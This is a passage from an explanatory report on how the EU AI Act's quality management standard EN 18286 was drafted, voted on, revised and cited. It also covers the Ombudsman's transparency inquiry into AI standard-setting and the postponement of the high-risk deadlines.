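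A large company could easily afford these prices, but they could put off a small charity or a worker who wanted to check one clause. Someone who knew about the Greek website could avoid paying, but that is a poor substitute for a single free copy on a European site. The price differences between countries are also hard to justify when the text is in the same language.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

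Access to the process behind the draft was a bigger issue than access to the draft itself. On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It wanted experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and committees' minutes and working documents to be public, and it wanted a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* records that the inquiry into the complaint opened on 26 September 2025, about a month before the enquiry on prEN 18286. In her opening letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked among other things how the Commission would review the substance of the standards.

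One part of the complaint concerned prEN 18286. In May 2025 the group had asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was then writing the draft. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not receive these documents directly and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. But it later told the Ombudsman that five officials from the AI Office unit that follows the standards can log in to JTC 21's folders. The Commission may be right that having access to a file is different from holding it, but the distinction does little to help someone who wants to know what the working group discussed.

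The European Commission sent that reply on 12 February 2026, three weeks after the enquiry closed. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission mainly argued that this ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing such documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

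That last point is true but answers only part of the complaint. People can read the text during an enquiry, but they can't see who wrote it, which alternatives the group rejected, or what other people said about it.

The two sides also disagreed about who dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory said that a few large companies do. The Commission acknowledged that it had no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because the independents may include consultants who work for companies. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for their clients' names for that reason. The Commission also defended a central role for industry, on the grounds that it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It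 refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

The reply says very little about prEN 18286. It mentions the quality management standard as one of Working Group 2's projects and explains why ISO/IEC 42001 could not replace it. It does not discuss the comments from the enquiry or any disputed clause.

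Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied on transparency. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

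The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced a request to the Commission for more transparency in how standards organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The inquiry dealt with AI standards as a group, and the announcement came six weeks after the Official Journal cited EN 18286. By the Commission's reasoning, that citation made the finished standard part of EU law, so the Commission must disclose its text but not the enquiry comments.

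## From the comments to a cited standard

The national standards bodies rejected prEN 18286 at enquiry. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft had missed both thresholds, one for members in favour and one for their share of the population. The standard therefore needed a formal vote, even though three months earlier CEN and CENELEC had created a way to skip it.

### The shortcut of October 2025

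On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC. A working group could start on a new proposal only after it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards allowed direct publication after a positive enquiry vote and asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

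MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved openly opposed the move to drafting groups, which departed from the usual consensus process. In their announcement, CEN and CENELEC called the package exceptional and temporary and promised that each working group would still see the drafts for final comments. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns. This had little effect on prEN 18286, because its working group agreed the text on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began.

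Direct publication mattered far more for this draft because it would have left the enquiry comments for a next version, to be started right after publication. A national body that wanted changes in the first edition therefore had a reason to vote "no", since a "yes" could lead to the text being published as it stood. The draft may have lost some votes for this reason, but no national body has publicly said so.

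### The enquiry vote

No tally is public, but the voting rules allow some conclusions. If all 34 members cast a vote, at least 16 voted against, because 19 votes in favour would have met the first threshold. Those voting against also represented more than 35% of the voting countries' total population, so they probably included some large countries.

Members from within the EU probably helped reject the draft. If ETUC was reporting the overall outcome, the "Blue-type" members, mostly from the EU, must have rejected it too, because their approval alone would have been enough to pass it.

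The working group agreed unanimously in October, but its experts act in a personal capacity, and their agreement does not bind the national bodies that vote later. Those bodies also consult people who never attended the group's meetings.

The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, somewhat more than the committee's own ballot in June 2025. The 27 on BSI's public web page are about 2% of the total. Other countries and the committee's members must have sent nearly all the rest, though British experts may also have commented through BSI without using the page.

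### Comment resolution and the HAS assessment

JTC 21 had little time to work through the comments. ETUC reported that the committee had adopted a calendar with strict time limits for this phase at its November 2025 plenary. By the February newsletter, the project editor had reviewed all 1,288 comments and proposed responses. Members of the group who disagreed with a response could ask for reconsideration, and the group planned to settle these requests in London from 2 to 6 March, with some people joining online. Reopening every comment would have meant handling more than 250 a day, so most of the editor's proposals must have stood without discussion.

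The HAS consultant then had to assess the text. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a notice on ETUC's work, confirms that the draft went out for formal vote after this review. The findings are not public, but since the vote went ahead, the consultant must have accepted the text or had any objections resolved.

The formal vote closed on 11 June. Formal votes last eight weeks, so it must have opened around 16 April, less than six weeks after the London meeting. The assessment normally takes 35 days, which would have taken up most of that time.

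That left no room for a second enquiry, which would have shown the public how the group had dealt with the objections that caused the first version to fail. People outside the committee had no further opportunity to comment.

### Three approval dates

The final draft passed. iTeh Standards lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date of the vote but gives no result by country, and CEN has not published one. Enough countries must have changed from "no" to "yes" or abstention, or joined the vote for the first time, for the text to meet both thresholds.

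CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice on the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July. Both dates can be correct if the first refers to the vote and the second to the formal ratification that follows it. 12 July was a Sunday, a month and a day after the vote closed, so it was more likely a date set by the procedure than the day of a meeting.

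BSI staff said in a webinar on 21 July that the standard had not yet been published. The catalogue entry gives 4 August as the publication date, but its status was still "Not Published", so the date may have been a forecast. Either way, the standard was published as EN 18286:2026 before the Commission cited it in October.

### What changed in the text

The published standard is on sale, and only parts of it can be compared with the enquiry draft using public sources. The catalogue's sample under the new title is still the October 2025 draft, which readers could mistake for the published text.

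The clearest change is in the scope, which now focuses mainly on high-risk systems and adds that the standard is not specific to any sector. It also no longer lists "improvement" among the things the standard covers, only definition, implementation and maintenance. The duty to improve the system may remain, since a scope only summarises the clauses that follow.

The drafters also narrowed the meaning of "provider". In the enquiry draft, clause 3.2.5 closely followed the Act's definition, which covers every provider of an AI system and developers of general-purpose AI models. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) reports that the final draft has a second note under which "provider" means the provider of a high-risk system. If so, each "the provider shall" is addressed to high-risk providers, and the maker of a spam filter has much less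 reason to think the standard was written for its product.

Such a company could still use parts of the standard voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for a provider outside the high-risk category. About 37% would need reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including the compliance strategy, would have no content because they depend on duties the provider does not have. These figures don't account for each clause's importance, and they come from a company that sells audits.

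Some clauses have new numbers. In the enquiry draft, clauses 7, 8 and 9 ended at 7.3, 8.7 and 9.6, but the BSI analysis refers to 7.4, 8.9.3 and 9.7. Incident reporting seems to have moved from 9.5 to 9.6, although other slides in the same presentation still use the draft's numbers. Companies that began preparing with the enquiry draft should check every clause reference in their procedures.

For several disputed points, the outcome is not public:

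- whether consultation with affected people, environmental measures or a channel for raising concerns became binding;
- whether the incident clause now includes the two-day limit for widespread infringements;
- whether Annex ZA still claims the same coverage of the Act.

The catalogue's overview mentions procedures for consulting interested parties. Annex A of the draft already contained those procedures as guidance, so the mention is not evidence of a new requirement.

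People outside the committee also cannot tell which comments led to the known changes. The narrower scope addresses an obvious objection to the draft, but it may also be part of a wider effort to clarify the drafts, since Working Group 2 was reviewing the scope of its risk management draft in December 2025 to make clear who it applied to. The HAS consultant may also have asked for a change.

### Citation in the Official Journal

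After the standard was published, the European Commission still had to decide whether to cite it. EU officials registered as "European Counsellors" had attended JTC 21's meetings but had not taken part in the drafting. The Commission still reviews the substance of each AI standard after publication and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law.

About four months after the formal vote, the Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

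A citation can carry restrictions that exclude particular clauses or requirements from the presumption of conformity. The brief notices from Digital Policy Alert and Ingenieros.es mention none, but a provider should check the decision and Annex ZA before relying on the standard.

### What a provider gains and what it still has to show

Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, a provider that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity for its QMS. The wording of the Commission's request had left doubt about whether the presumption would apply to Article 17, but the citation is at least a sign that the Commission considers the standard suitable for its purpose.

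The benefit is much smaller for the AI system itself. The European Commission states in the request that the presumption extends only as far as a cited standard covers the requirements. In the enquiry draft, the only part of Articles 9 to 15 that Annex ZA listed as covered was the first sentence of Article 11(1). The table below lists the other standards JTC 21 is preparing for these articles.

| Article | Subject | Standard meant to support it |
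|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Data and data governance | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | EN 18286, in part |
| 12 | Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 13 and 14 | Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229-2, prEN 18282 |

Until the Commission cites those standards, a provider must prove compliance with most of these articles another way. The Irish recruitment firm in the earlier example could rely on EN 18286 for its procedures on testing, suppliers and monitoring. It would still have to defend its limit of three percentage points on the gap between women and men, and show that its data and risk controls meet the Act.

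Naderi and colleagues stress that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product. The provider must still complete the conformity assessment, sign the EU declaration of conformity and apply the CE marking where required. A notified body that examines the technical documentation can ask for more evidence, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough.

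Most providers of the AI systems listed in Annex III assess themselves, and following the standard gives them the presumption of conformity with or without a certificate. The claim in the BSI presentation that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI must undergo a third-party assessment is wrong, and it could lead companies to buy services they don't need.

### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and a year later to AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I. On 19 November 2025, three weeks into the enquiry on prEN 18286, the Commission proposed delaying them. According to ETUC's December newsletter, the plan would link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support.

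The final law sets fixed dates. The European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the regulation is known, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, a delay of 12 months.

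The Act will therefore take full effect only in 2028, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes in its updated timeline.

Late standards were a stated reason for delaying the high-risk rules, and the history of EN 18286 supports it. The Council of the European Union circulated slides that gave April 2025 as the original deadline for the standards, 14 months before the formal vote on EN 18286 closed. EN 18286 was ahead of the other requested standards, but it was still cited ten weeks after the high-risk rules were first due to apply. The risk management draft was still out for public comment at the end of July 2026. Without the postponement, providers would have had to use their own methods to prove compliance with most of the requirements.

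Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The standards were one motive for the new law, but the Commission presented it as part of a wider package to reduce the burden on business. The law also simplified documentation for smaller companies.

The new date gives providers of Annex III systems more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of their duties. They can use that time to set up the QMS, but how long they will have to apply the risk management standard depends on when JTC 21 finishes it and the Commission cites it.
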